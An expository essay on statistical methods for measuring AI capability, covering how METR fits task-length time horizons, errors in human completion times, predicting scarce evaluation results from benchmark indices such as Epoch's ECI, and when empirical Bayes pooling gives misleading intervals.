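### How METR fits a time horizon

Abilities in the Rasch model have no natural unit. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, supplied one by using the time a task takes a person as the measure of its difficulty. In METR's formula, the log-odds that a system with a 50% time horizon of h solves a task of length t are

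ln( p / (1 − p) ) = β (ln h − ln t)

Here β ln h takes the place of ability and β ln t the place of difficulty. The slope β determines how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. Setting p to any other level and solving for t gives the horizon at that level:

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon, for example, is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

METR finds the h and β that maximise the likelihood of a system's results. It weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks has a total weight of four. It computes the interval with a bootstrap that resamples families, then tasks within them, then runs, so the interval accounts for the possibility that METR might have written other tasks. METR fits each system separately, using only that system's results and the human completion times that set the task difficulties, so results from earlier systems don't affect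 a new system's estimate.

In January 2026, METR expanded the suite, raising the number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. This is a natural test of the information formula. The table gives horizons in minutes with 95% intervals.

| System | Before | After | Upper limit ÷ lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | 11.5, then 4.3 |
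| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | 4.1, then 4.1 |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | 3.4, then 2.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | 3.4, then 3.3 |
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | 4.0, then 4.7 |

The new tasks greatly improved the estimate for Opus 4.5, which had a fair chance of completing tasks of that length, but did not improve the estimate for GPT-4, which would fail nearly all of them.

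The improvement did not last long. In February, METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's next system, Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, attributed the wide interval to the suite being nearly saturated. Of the 19 software-engineering tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once and four reliably. The longest task in the suite is under 30 hours, less than half the upper limit of 66 hours. The data therefore could not directly rule out a horizon that long, and the upper limit depends on the shape of the curve.

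### What a shared slope borrows

When a curve has only two parameters, results at one end of the range can affect the fit at the other. In a January note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) noted that a system can lower its own 80% horizon by doing better on the long tasks it usually fails. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, from March, describes a test in which the data for Opus 4.6 were altered so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones.

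The reason is that Opus 4.6 had failed a few trivial tasks. A steep curve makes such failures almost impossible, so the fitted curve was shallow. A shallow curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve could be steeper, and the 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours.

One remedy is to give all systems the same slope and let only their horizons differ. For Opus 4.6, METR's figures imply a slope of about 0.6 when it is free to vary and 0.84 when all systems share it. The results are quite different:

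| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Own slope | 12 hours | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| Shared slope | 8 hours 20 minutes | 1 hour 35 minutes |

With a shared slope, the model uses data from earlier systems to estimate how quickly success declines with task length. METR could observe the whole decline for those systems, from near-certain success to near-certain failure, but for Opus 4.6 the suite covers mainly the upper part. Opus 4.6's own results are then needed only to estimate the curve's position.

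The slope also converts uncertainty about ability into uncertainty about length. If the difficulties and the slope are known, the 95% interval for a horizon extends in each direction by a factor of

exp(1.96 × standard error of ability / β)

This factor is 2.6 with 24 even-odds tasks and a slope of 0.84. It is 5.3 in the suite with 20 nearly solved tasks, and would rise to 10 there if the slope were 0.6.

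Until March, METR's software mistakenly included a penalty that shrank every slope towards zero. Removing it reduced the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%. Shrinking slopes towards zero makes little sense, since nobody thinks that success is unrelated to task length, but shrinking them towards their average is easier to defend. When METR tried this, predictions for unseen tasks kept improving as the shrinkage grew stronger, so giving every system the same slope (complete pooling) worked best.

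METR compared about a dozen kinds of curve by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting each system's results on it. The logistic curve with a shared slope had the lowest error on both measures. This is good evidence that a shared slope works for the systems in the data, but an average over past systems cannot show that the next one will have the same slope.

A new system might keep track of long projects unusually well. Its success rate would then fall more slowly with task length, and the shared slope would make the estimate of its 50% horizon too short. For Opus 4.6, the estimated chance of success on a 100-hour task is 22% with its own slope and 11% with the shared one. No task in the suite was long enough to show which is right, which matters to a developer worried about week-long autonomous cyber operations. An evaluator should fit both versions and report the difference,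 particularly when most of the system's results lie on one side of its horizon.

The standard extension of the Rasch model lets the slope vary by task instead of by system, because some tasks separate strong systems from weak ones better than others do. METR lists this among the changes it has not yet made.

The choice of curve matters less than the choice of tasks. For Opus 4.6, switching between reasonable curves changed the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2. The uncertainty from the particular tasks in the suite is often a factor of two in each direction. When METR used only its private tasks, the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to just over 7. Nearly all of the drop came from removing RE-Bench, a set of five public machine-learning tasks. Opus 4.6 scored between 86% and 100% on four RE-Bench tasks where its predecessor had scored at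 most 50%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the suite's public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

### Letting the results correct the difficulties

All of METR's curves use human completion time as the measure of task difficulty. A task that takes people an hour counts as harder than one that takes them 20 minutes, even if every AI system does better on it. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, relaxed this assumption in a reanalysis of METR's public data, which covers 26 systems and 228 tasks in 79 families. They used the shared-slope curve as their baseline after confirming that it predicted better than METR's original method on 11 of 12 measures.

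Their first change was to replace the straight line in log time with a flexible curve f:

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = a_s − β f(log₂ t)

The curve is a *spline*, made of cubic pieces that join smoothly, and it can never fall as tasks get longer. METR had tried splines, but they did not beat the baseline. Nguyen and Fithian think this was because METR fitted a separate spline to each system, whereas they use one spline for all 26.

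Their second model goes further and gives each task its own difficulty:

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = a_s − β dᵢ, with dᵢ = f(log₂ tᵢ) + family effect + task effect

The two effects have normal distributions centred on zero, with spreads that can vary with task length. Like the Fay–Herriot model, this model combines a prediction with the observed results. Here, the prediction is based on the task's length and family. For example, a two-hour task that weak systems regularly solve gets a lower difficulty estimate than other two-hour tasks.

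The model also allows for one system's repeated runs on a task to have similar results. If runs were independent, then given the baseline's success rates, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Nguyen and Fithian therefore used a beta-binomial model, as AISI did for GAIA.

The fitting algorithm alternates between estimating the difficulties from the current abilities and curve, and re-estimating the abilities and curve from those difficulties. A system's time horizon then comes from averaging its chance of success over the difficulties that a new task of length t, from a new family, might have. The 50% horizon is the length at which this average is one half.

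Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR ignores how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and that this makes its 80% horizons about ten times too long. Such differences do lower the average success rate. If difficulties have a standard deviation of 2 log-odds, a system with an 80% chance on a task of typical difficulty solves only about 70% of tasks of that length. But METR fits its curve directly to the results on easy and hard tasks alike, so the curve should already be close to the average success rate at each length. The more flexible curves that METR tried in March also generally lengthened the 80% horizons of recent systems rather than shortening them, in some cases doubling them.

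Nguyen and Fithian tested their models by dividing the 79 task families into five groups and predicting each group from the other four. Dividing by family matters because a model fitted to three tasks from a family could predict the fourth too easily. They used four scores, two for the predicted probabilities as a whole and two for the 50% and 80% horizons, and calculated each one under three weightings of the families. Both new models beat the baseline on all 12 combinations.

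Most of the gain came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, roughly those of the GPT-4 era. Some of the new estimates for these systems fall outside METR's published 95% intervals. The baseline and the two new models give nearly the same estimates for the strongest systems, so the better method hardly changes the horizons that matter most for safety now.

The gain was in that range because the curve f is almost flat from 2 to 30 minutes. Tasks of 5 minutes and 25 minutes are about equally hard for AI systems, so a slight improvement in ability can move a system's horizon across the whole range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement in ability than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten and look the same on METR's chart. Horizons between 2 and 30 minutes are also hard to estimate, because a small error in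 estimated ability produces a large error in the horizon.

Nguyen and Fithian plotted the abilities a_s directly and found that, after rescaling, these matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and better than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons did. METR's straight-line method seems to measure general ability on the suite quite well, but to convert it into lengths of time that are somewhat wrong in the flat stretch. An evaluator who only wants to know whether a new system is more capable than the last could compare abilities and skip the conversion.

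The reanalysis assumes that one number describes each system's ability, that METR's tasks are representative, and that human times mean the same thing across tasks. An evaluator in another domain should first check whether human time predicts difficulty there. It does for software, but METR found only a weak relation for tasks about understanding videos.

### Errors in the human times

Human times are themselves estimates. METR typically has about four professionals attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks, it has no valid measurements and relies on an expert's judgement. These judgements can be badly wrong. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that METR's data put the easy version of one task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

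In its March note, METR measured the noise in its task lengths by comparing different people's times on the same task, and by comparing expert estimates with measured times where it had both. About 80% of individual times were within a factor of three of the true length, and 80% of expert estimates were within a factor of four. The longest tasks in the suite are probably shorter than their labels, because tasks whose lengths were overestimated are more likely to end up among the longest. This would make the estimated horizons of the strongest systems too long.

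METR tried two corrections. Capping task lengths at eight hours reduced the 50% horizons of recent systems by 10% to 15%. The other method, SIMEX, adds increasing amounts of artificial noise to the lengths, records how the horizon changes, and extrapolates back to estimate the horizon without noise.

| Opus 4.6, 50% horizon | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Own slope | 12 hours | 7 hours 38 minutes |
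| Shared slope | 8 hours 20 minutes | 7 hours 51 minutes |

The correction brings the two estimates close together, which further supports the shared slope. But the correction is very uncertain. Adding about as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

A reanalysis from the end of November, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found a bias in the opposite direction. METR leaves people who attempted a task and failed out of its averages, although they would presumably have needed longer than those who succeeded. Counting them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, about as much as METR's correction for noise would lower the figure for Opus 4.6. The direction of the net error is unclear.

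ErnestScribbler also included the uncertainty in each human time when estimating the horizons. This widened the intervals by only 14%, because random errors on different tasks partly cancel and most of the uncertainty already came from the choice of tasks. But an error shared by all the tasks would not cancel. If METR's professionals were consistently faster or slower than the intended expert, by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3.

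Such a shared error matters for a threshold stated in hours, but it does not affect comparisons between systems or the rate of growth. In every variant that ErnestScribbler tried, the doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10%. The mix of tasks had a larger effect. When METR enlarged its suite in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The trend might also change if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, which ErnestScribbler could not test, because the measured lengths of those tasks would then be too short relative to the rest.

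### Beyond the end of the suite

By May 2026, METR had added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so evaluating systems beyond that range requires other evidence. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above" an earlier Anthropic system, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable results. It based this mainly on one task, a contest in training a small language system quickly, and on what Anthropic had told it. The contest's graded score is more informative than a single pass or fail, which would leave a standard error of 2 log-odds even if both outcomes were equally likely, but it covers only one kind of work.

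Longer tasks are the obvious solution. In March, Cotra, who works at METR, doubted that her colleagues could produce enough of them to keep up with AI systems through the end of the year. METR released an updated suite on 20 November. According to Newsroom America, it contains more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) uses the suite to assess public systems. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

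A working week is beyond the range in which Nguyen and Fithian could estimate the relation between task length and difficulty. They see no reason why it should stay close to a straight line for longer tasks. Cotra gives a reason to expect it to flatten. A month-long software project can usually be split into parts that different people can do separately, while an hour of debugging can't usefully be divided. If a system can do each part and keep the records that connect them, a three-month project may be little harder for it than a three-week one. Its measured horizon could then jump from weeks to months after a small gain in ability. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing up a large project well is a long and difficult task.

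The open-ended tasks raise a different problem for the Rasch model, which gives each system a single ability. In one of these tasks, systems graded philosophical arguments worse than people did, while their results on checkable tasks kept improving. If the two kinds of work require different abilities, a single estimate will depend on how many tasks of each kind the evaluation includes. A model with a separate ability for each kind would show the difference, but it would have to estimate each ability from fewer tasks.

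## Borrowing from other benchmarks

An evaluator who can test a system on only 24 hard cyber tasks can often find that system's scores on dozens of public benchmarks. If systems that do well on those benchmarks also tend to do well on the cyber tasks, a new system's public scores are evidence of how well it will do on the cyber tasks before it attempts any of them.

To use them, the evaluator first combines the public scores of many systems into one measure of general ability, C. Some earlier systems will have attempted both the benchmarks and the scarce suite, and a regression on those systems relates the true success rate θ to C:

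θ_s = a + b C_s + u_s, with u_s ~ N(0, A)

Putting the new system's C into this line gives a predicted success rate, which becomes the centre of the prior. The final estimate is the empirical Bayes weighted average of this prediction and the system's observed success rate. This is the Fay–Herriot model with general ability in place of release date. The evaluator has to leave the suite's own results out of C, or the same tasks would count twice.

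Evaluators already borrow from other evidence informally. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The system solved some that every public system METR had tested had failed, so the tasks could not put an upper limit on its ability. METR still judged it "roughly on-trend", based on the record of earlier systems and a little information from Anthropic. For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) had the 212 benchmark scores, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee. A reader of such a judgement cannot tell how much weight each kind of evidence got, whereas anyone can see the weights in a regression, although it can also be wrong. In its November assessment of AI research at Anthropic, METR acknowledged that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted was open to several plausible interpretations.

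### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes a ready-made measure of general ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, from December 2025, describes the model behind it. Each system has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope k. If p is the score that system s should get on benchmark b, then

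ln( p / (1 − p) ) = k_b (C_s − D_b)

This is the Rasch model with whole benchmarks in place of tasks, plus a slope that determines how quickly scores rise from near zero to near 100% as systems improve. On a multiple-choice test with four options, the curve starts at 25%, the expected score from guessing. The first version covered around 40 benchmarks and 200 systems.

Two systems can be compared even if they took different benchmarks, as long as other systems' scores connect those benchmarks. Suppose an older system scored 88% on an easy benchmark and 27% on a hard one. In log-odds these are 2 and −1, so if both slopes are 1, the hard benchmark is 3 units harder. A newer system took only the hard benchmark and scored 50%, a log-odds of 0. It is therefore 1 unit more capable than the older system and should score 95% on the easy benchmark.

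One shared system is enough here only because we assumed the slopes. If the hard benchmark had a slope of 2, the newer system would be half a unit ahead, and its expected score on the easy benchmark would be 92%. Estimating both a benchmark's difficulty and its slope requires at least two shared systems of different ability. When a benchmark shares only a few systems with the others, any error in its estimated difficulty or slope carries over to the ability estimate of every system tested only on that benchmark.

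In November 2026, Epoch switched the ECI from a frequentist method to a Bayesian one. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) says the new method gives better-justified uncertainty estimates. Scores for systems stronger than GPT-4 changed by only about one point on average (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The same newsletter reports a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, compared with 169 for GPT-6 Astra.

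The new method also gives the probability that one system is more capable than another. For Astra, it is 72% against Claude Opus 5.5 and 99% against Claude Fable 5.1. If the posterior is roughly normal, the estimated gap is only 0.6 times its standard deviation in the first comparison and 2.3 times in the second. These probabilities are about general capability as the benchmarks measure it. They would overstate the certainty about which system is better at hacking, because they leave out the scatter u around the regression line.

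Perfect scores are also a problem, because a score of 100% has infinite log-odds. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) discusses replacing them with slightly lower scores. The choice of replacement is arbitrary, but 99% has log-odds of 4.6 and 99.9% has 6.9. This choice matters most for the strongest systems, which have the most perfect scores.

### Predicting time horizons from an index

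METR's time horizon is the scarce measure that people most often predict this way. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) regressed horizons on an aggregate capability score, with an R² of 0.977 across 14 reasoning-era systems. The regression predicted a 50% horizon of 16 hours for Claude Mythos before METR had tested the model. This prediction is hard to check because METR called its measurements unreliable beyond 16 hours.

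An R² this high looks like a licence to skip the expensive test. Suppose the 14 horizons typically differ from their average by a factor of three, which is a standard deviation of 1.1 in natural logs. The scatter around the line is then

1.1 × √(1 − 0.977) × √(13/12) = 0.17

or about 19%. METR's direct interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.64. The weight formula would give the direct measurement a weight of 0.07 and the index the other 0.93.

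The scatter of 0.17 around the regression line understates the uncertainty in a new system's horizon on other tasks. METR puts the uncertainty from its choice of tasks at often a factor of two in each direction, a standard deviation of about 0.35. If those errors were independent from one system to the next, they alone would scatter the points twice as widely as observed. They must therefore be largely shared, because every system faces much the same tasks, and a suite that happens to favour AI systems lengthens all the horizons together. The shared error shifts the regression line, and with it the horizon predicted for the new system. A close fit shows that the index can predict what METR's suite will measure, but an evaluator who wants the horizon on other tasks has to add the shared error back into the uncertainty.

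A February 2026 forecast is a better test of accuracy because METR later measured both systems it covered, Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex. The forecaster added four newer benchmarks to Epoch's framework, fitted it to ten benchmarks in total, and regressed METR's horizons on the resulting scores for eight recent systems. Opus had scores on only four of the ten benchmarks and Codex on only three, with one benchmark in common.

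The first fit put Opus far ahead, largely because of one very high score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles. Then Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also did extremely well on the test. Refitting the model with Gemini's score lowered the test's estimated difficulty and put Codex slightly above Opus, although neither system had changed. Donahue lists METR horizons of about 12 hours for Opus and 5.8 for Codex, so the refit had the order wrong.

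The forecaster had distrusted the first fit and guessed 8.7 hours for Opus, which was 27% too low, and 8.25 hours for Codex, which was 42% too high. Part of the error came from METR's software, which then still had a penalty on slopes. The penalty lengthened recent horizons, so with it the error would be smaller for Codex and larger for Opus. The forecaster also suspected that both companies had selectively published scores that made their systems look good. This is a good reason to prefer benchmarks that one outside body has run on every system, even if that leaves fewer benchmarks to use.

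In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared predictions of this kind with what OpenAI and Google report about their internal work. At 80% success, the horizons predicted from Epoch's index were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the best system on 1 September, the prediction was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of 12 minutes.

Naam concludes that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. Some of the gap may come from the measure itself. Naam discusses the objection that some real tasks are impossible, and an 80% horizon is very sensitive to such tasks. If a fifth of the short requests inside a company fail because they are unclear or cannot be done, even a perfect system would barely reach 80% at any task length. But no benchmark index could have predicted those failures either. The prediction applies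 to tasks like those in the regression, while a developer's threshold usually concerns real work.

### Task by task

Epoch's index treats each benchmark as a unit. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to individual tasks and uses it to infer how long each would take a person. This could save evaluators the cost of timing professionals.

The researchers combined the results of many systems on five sources:

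- METR's original 170 tasks
- software repairs from SWE-bench Verified
- 38 machine-learning competitions from MLE-bench
- professional tasks from GDPval, which covers 44 occupations
- hacking-competition challenges from Cybench

They fitted a difficulty and a slope for every task and an ability for every system, using hierarchical priors. METR's tasks came with human times, so these could calibrate the scale:

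ln(human time) = intercept + slope × difficulty

The fit had an R² of 0.81, and each extra unit of difficulty multiplied the human time by 2.26. Applying this line to the other benchmarks gave an estimated human time for every task that at least one system had solved.

Cybench is the most relevant check for a cyber evaluator, because the organisers of its competitions recorded how long the first human team took to solve each challenge. BRIDGE's estimates were between half and twice the recorded time for 92.3% of the tasks, but they explained less than half of the variation between tasks (R² = 0.45). They were still better than the alternatives. Estimates from raw success rates were much too short, while Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, which read the task descriptions, ordered the tasks roughly correctly but overestimated how long they took.

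Liu and colleagues excluded the Cybench tasks that no system had solved, because the results show that those tasks are very difficult but not how difficult. This is statistically sensible, but those tasks matter a great deal in a dangerous-capability evaluation, because if a new system solves one, the evaluator would most like to know how hard it was.

The straight line is also doubtful between 2 and 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely changes with task length. An evaluator who uses the line to convert a difficulty into a time therefore cannot distinguish between lengths in that range.

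Missing results seem to be less of a problem. The systems had attempted only 51% of the possible pairs of system and task. When Liu and colleagues removed half of those results at random and refitted the model, the rank correlation between the old and new estimates was 0.97 for task difficulty and 0.99 for system ability. This test is lenient, though, because evaluators rarely skip tasks at random and tend to skip the expensive ones.

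BRIDGE reproduced the growth of time horizons well, with a doubling time of about six months, but not their level. It estimated a horizon of roughly two hours for the strongest system in its data. Those data included Claude Opus 4.5, for which METR estimates 5 hours 20 minutes, with a lower limit of 2 hours 50 minutes. One possible reason is that BRIDGE's single ability estimate averages over professional office work and machine-learning competitions as well as METR's tasks. The systems also ran with different tools. Liu and colleagues rank Opus 4.5 above Gemini 3 Pro, whereas Epoch ranked Gemini higher. They attribute such differences to the choice of benchmarks and treat them as a sign of how uncertain the forecasts are.

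### Evidence for cyber, biology and AI research

All the fits so far concern software or general office work. The link from a general index to AI research has the best support, since METR's suite contains machine-learning tasks, but the high R² is for the whole suite. BRIDGE shows that a common scale can partly predict which hacking challenges are hard, but it does not show that general ability predicts a system's success at hacking. Neither work included a biology suite.

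Research on safe behaviour suggests that a single score may not be enough to describe a system. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks across 192 systems. It took three factors to explain most of the variation: how strictly a system refuses requests, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. These are habits rather than abilities, and abilities may well be more strongly correlated. But an evaluator of a private cyber suite may have only eight systems with which to check this, compared with the study's 192.

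With eight systems, even an impressive correlation is weak evidence. Suppose the index and the suite have a correlation of 0.87. The usual interval comes from transforming the correlation r to a scale on which its error is nearly normal:

½ ln( (1 + r) / (1 − r) ) ± 1.96 / √(n − 3)

Transforming back gives an interval from 0.43 to 0.98, so the index could account for anywhere from 18% to 95% of the variation between systems. The same formula gives an interval from 0.93 to 0.99 for Donahue's R² of 0.977.

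Time creates a second problem. Newer systems are better at nearly everything, so any two benchmarks will correlate across a few years of releases, even if they test unrelated skills. The *partial correlation* removes the part that release date explains. For an index x, a suite y and a date t, it is

( r_xy − r_xt r_yt ) / √( (1 − r_xt²)(1 − r_yt²) )

If all three correlations are 0.90, the partial correlation is 0.09 / 0.19 = 0.47, so the index accounts for about 22% of the variance that release date leaves unexplained. Opus 4.6 and Codex came out at almost the same time and scored about equally on the refitted index, but their measured horizons differed by a factor of two. Before borrowing from an index, an evaluator should check that it predicts results on the suite better than release date alone does.

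### The cost of extrapolation

A new system that sets a record on the index is at or beyond the end of the regression line, where the prediction is least certain. The prediction has three sources of error: the new system's own scatter around the line, the error in the line's height, and the error in its slope, which grows with distance. If s is the scatter around the line (the square root of A), n the number of earlier systems and C̄ their average ability, then

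variance of prediction error = s² [ 1 + 1/n + (C − C̄)² / Σ(C_i − C̄)² ]

The sum in the last term is n − 1 times the variance of the earlier systems' abilities. For eight earlier systems and a new one three standard deviations beyond their mean,

1 + 1/8 + 9/7 = 2.41, and √2.41 = 1.55

so the typical error is 1.55 times the scatter around the line. If the eight systems were evenly spaced, the next one in the series would be only 1.8 standard deviations beyond the mean. Three standard deviations is about where the twelfth would be.

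The evaluator usually also has to estimate s from the same few systems. A 95% interval then needs a multiplier from Student's t-distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. For eight systems, the multiplier is 2.45 instead of 1.96. The table shows both effects in multiples of s.

| Distance from mean | Typical error, 8 systems | 95% interval, 8 systems | Typical error, 20 systems | 95% interval, 20 systems |
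|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.06 | ±2.6 | 1.02 | ±2.2 |
| 1 SD | 1.13 | ±2.8 | 1.05 | ±2.2 |
| 2 SD | 1.30 | ±3.2 | 1.12 | ±2.4 |
| 3 SD | 1.55 | ±3.8 | 1.23 | ±2.6 |
| 4 SD | 1.85 | ±4.5 | 1.38 | ±2.9 |

In the cyber example, earlier systems score 30% on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Suppose their scores have a correlation of 0.87 with the index, which leaves a standard deviation of 5 points around the regression line. The line then rises by 8.7 points for each standard deviation of the index, and it predicts a score of 56% for a system three standard deviations above the mean. Combining that prediction with 12 successes in 24 tasks gives the following results, depending on which errors the evaluator counts.

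| Errors counted in the prediction | Prediction's standard deviation | Estimate | 95% interval | Chance of exceeding 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scatter around the line only | 5 points | 55% | 46–64% | 86% |
| Also the distance from earlier systems | 7.8 points | 54% | 42–66% | 73% |
| Also the earlier systems' sampling error | 13.6 points | 52% | 36–68% | 60% |
| No prediction, tasks alone | – | 50% | 30–70% | 50% |

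The third row is the realistic one. The first two assume that the evaluator knows the earlier systems' true success rates, but those systems also attempted only 24 tasks each. Sampling adds a variance of about 0.00875 to each of their scores, so the points scatter around the line with a variance of 0.0025 + 0.00875 = 0.01125. The position of the line is uncertain in proportion, and the variance of the prediction becomes

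0.0025 + 0.01125 × (1/8 + 9/7) = 0.0184

With a prediction this uncertain, the index narrows the interval from 40 points to 32. Running the new system on about 13 more tasks would narrow it by the same amount. If the evaluator can still run the earlier systems, testing them on more tasks would also help, because the line would then be estimated more precisely for every later system.

Pulling the same score of 12 out of 24 towards the plain average of 30% gave an estimate of 40% and an 8% probability that the system was above the threshold. Using the index raises that probability to 60%. The whole difference comes from whether the evaluator expects a system that is far ahead on public benchmarks to be ahead at hacking too.

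None of these intervals allows for a bend in the line. All eight earlier systems are weaker than the new one, so their results cannot show whether success keeps rising at the same rate beyond their level. The flat stretch in time horizons is an example of such a bend, where a straight line through the horizons of earlier, weaker systems would have predicted a much smaller jump.

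## When borrowing misleads: new architectures and unusual profiles

Earlier systems can predict a new one poorly for several reasons, including a bend in the regression line. Pooling can still improve the estimate when the prediction is somewhat wrong, because it also reduces noise. It makes the estimate worse once the prediction error exceeds a threshold determined by the between-system variance A and the sampling variance σ².

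### The break-even distance

Take a single system whose true success rate θ is fixed, and let D = θ − μ be its distance from the group's prediction. The pooled estimate wθ̂ + (1 − w)μ has

bias = −(1 − w)D and variance = w²σ²

Its expected squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias. The plain score has no bias, so its expected squared error is σ². Pooling therefore helps this system if

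w²σ² + (1 − w)²D² < σ²

Subtracting w²σ² from both sides and dividing by (1 − w)² gives

D² < σ² (1 − w²) / (1 − w)² = σ² (1 + w) / (1 − w)

Since w = A / (A + σ²), the fraction (1 + w) / (1 − w) equals (2A + σ²) / σ², and so

D² < 2A + σ²

This is Hull and Kolesár's condition in another form, and it gives the same 17.3 percentage points when A and σ² are both 0.01, as in the cyber example. Adding tasks shortens this distance, but never below √(2A), which is 14.1 points here.

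For the earlier system, which would solve 60% of all such tasks, the pooled estimate averages 45%. The bias of 15 points contributes 0.0225 to the expected squared error, and noise contributes 0.5² × 0.01 = 0.0025. The total of 0.025 is 2.5 times the expected squared error of the system's own score, which is 0.01.

The interval extends 1.96 × √0.005 = 13.9 points either side of the estimate, so it contains this system's true rate of 60% only when the estimate is at least 46.1%. The estimate varies around 45% with a standard deviation of 5 points, so the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only about 41% of the time.

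The table repeats the calculation for other true rates, with the sampling variance held at 0.01.

| True rate | Average pooled estimate | Squared error ÷ that of plain score | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 0.25 | 99.4% |
| 40% | 35% | 0.5 | 96% |
| 50% | 40% | 1.25 | 78% |
| 60% | 45% | 2.5 | 41% |
| 70% | 50% | 4.25 | 11% |

For an unusual system, the coverage of pooled intervals also depends heavily on the number of tasks. When the true rate is 60%, coverage is 5% with six tasks, 41% with 24 and 76% with 96. The intervals are therefore worst when there are few tasks, which is also when pooling is most tempting.

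### Right on average and wrong for one system

The 95% label is still correct on average if true rates follow the prior. Only about one system in 740 would then have a rate of 60% or more, and coverage above 95% for systems with rates near 30% makes up for the shortfall among such outliers.

The label refers to *empirical Bayes coverage*, a term that *Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* (2026) attributes to Morris (1983). It is the chance that the interval contains the true rate when the true rate is drawn at random from the group's distribution. *Individual coverage* is the same chance for one system, with its true rate held fixed. *Average coverage* is the mean of the individual coverages over a given group. *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* (Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller, 2020) points out that average coverage does not require treating the true values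 as random.

A group of 20 systems shows how little the average can reveal. Suppose that 19 have a true rate of 30% and one has a rate of 70%. Their mean is 32% and their standard deviation is 9 points, close to the prior in the example. With the coverages from the table,

(19 × 99.4% + 11%) / 20 = 95%

The method is correctly calibrated for the group as a whole, but its interval misses the true value nine times out of ten for the only system above the threshold.

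In *Coverage Properties of Empirical Bayes Intervals*, Hoff (2022) considers the same case of equal variances and shows that coverage for an individual group approaches zero as its true value moves away from the rest. Hoff's examples of such outliers are students with low test-taking ability and counties with high levels of radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses. These are likely to be the groups of highest concern. The same is true in a safety evaluation, where a wrong interval matters much more for an unusually capable system than for the weakest one.

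### False reassurance and false alarms

The bias, −(1 − w)D, is negative whenever a system is better than the group predicts. Developers intend each new system to be better than the last, so the average of earlier systems is usually too low, and the pooled estimate tends to make the new system look safer than it is. A system with a true success rate of 60% has a 79% chance of solving at least 13 of the 24 tasks, which puts its own score above the 50% threshold. Its pooled estimate exceeds 50% only if it solves at least 17, which has a 19% chance of happening.

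Extrapolating a trend avoids part of this bias, but trends can also change. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra chose a higher number because growth might have sped up. By March, after METR had estimated a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative.

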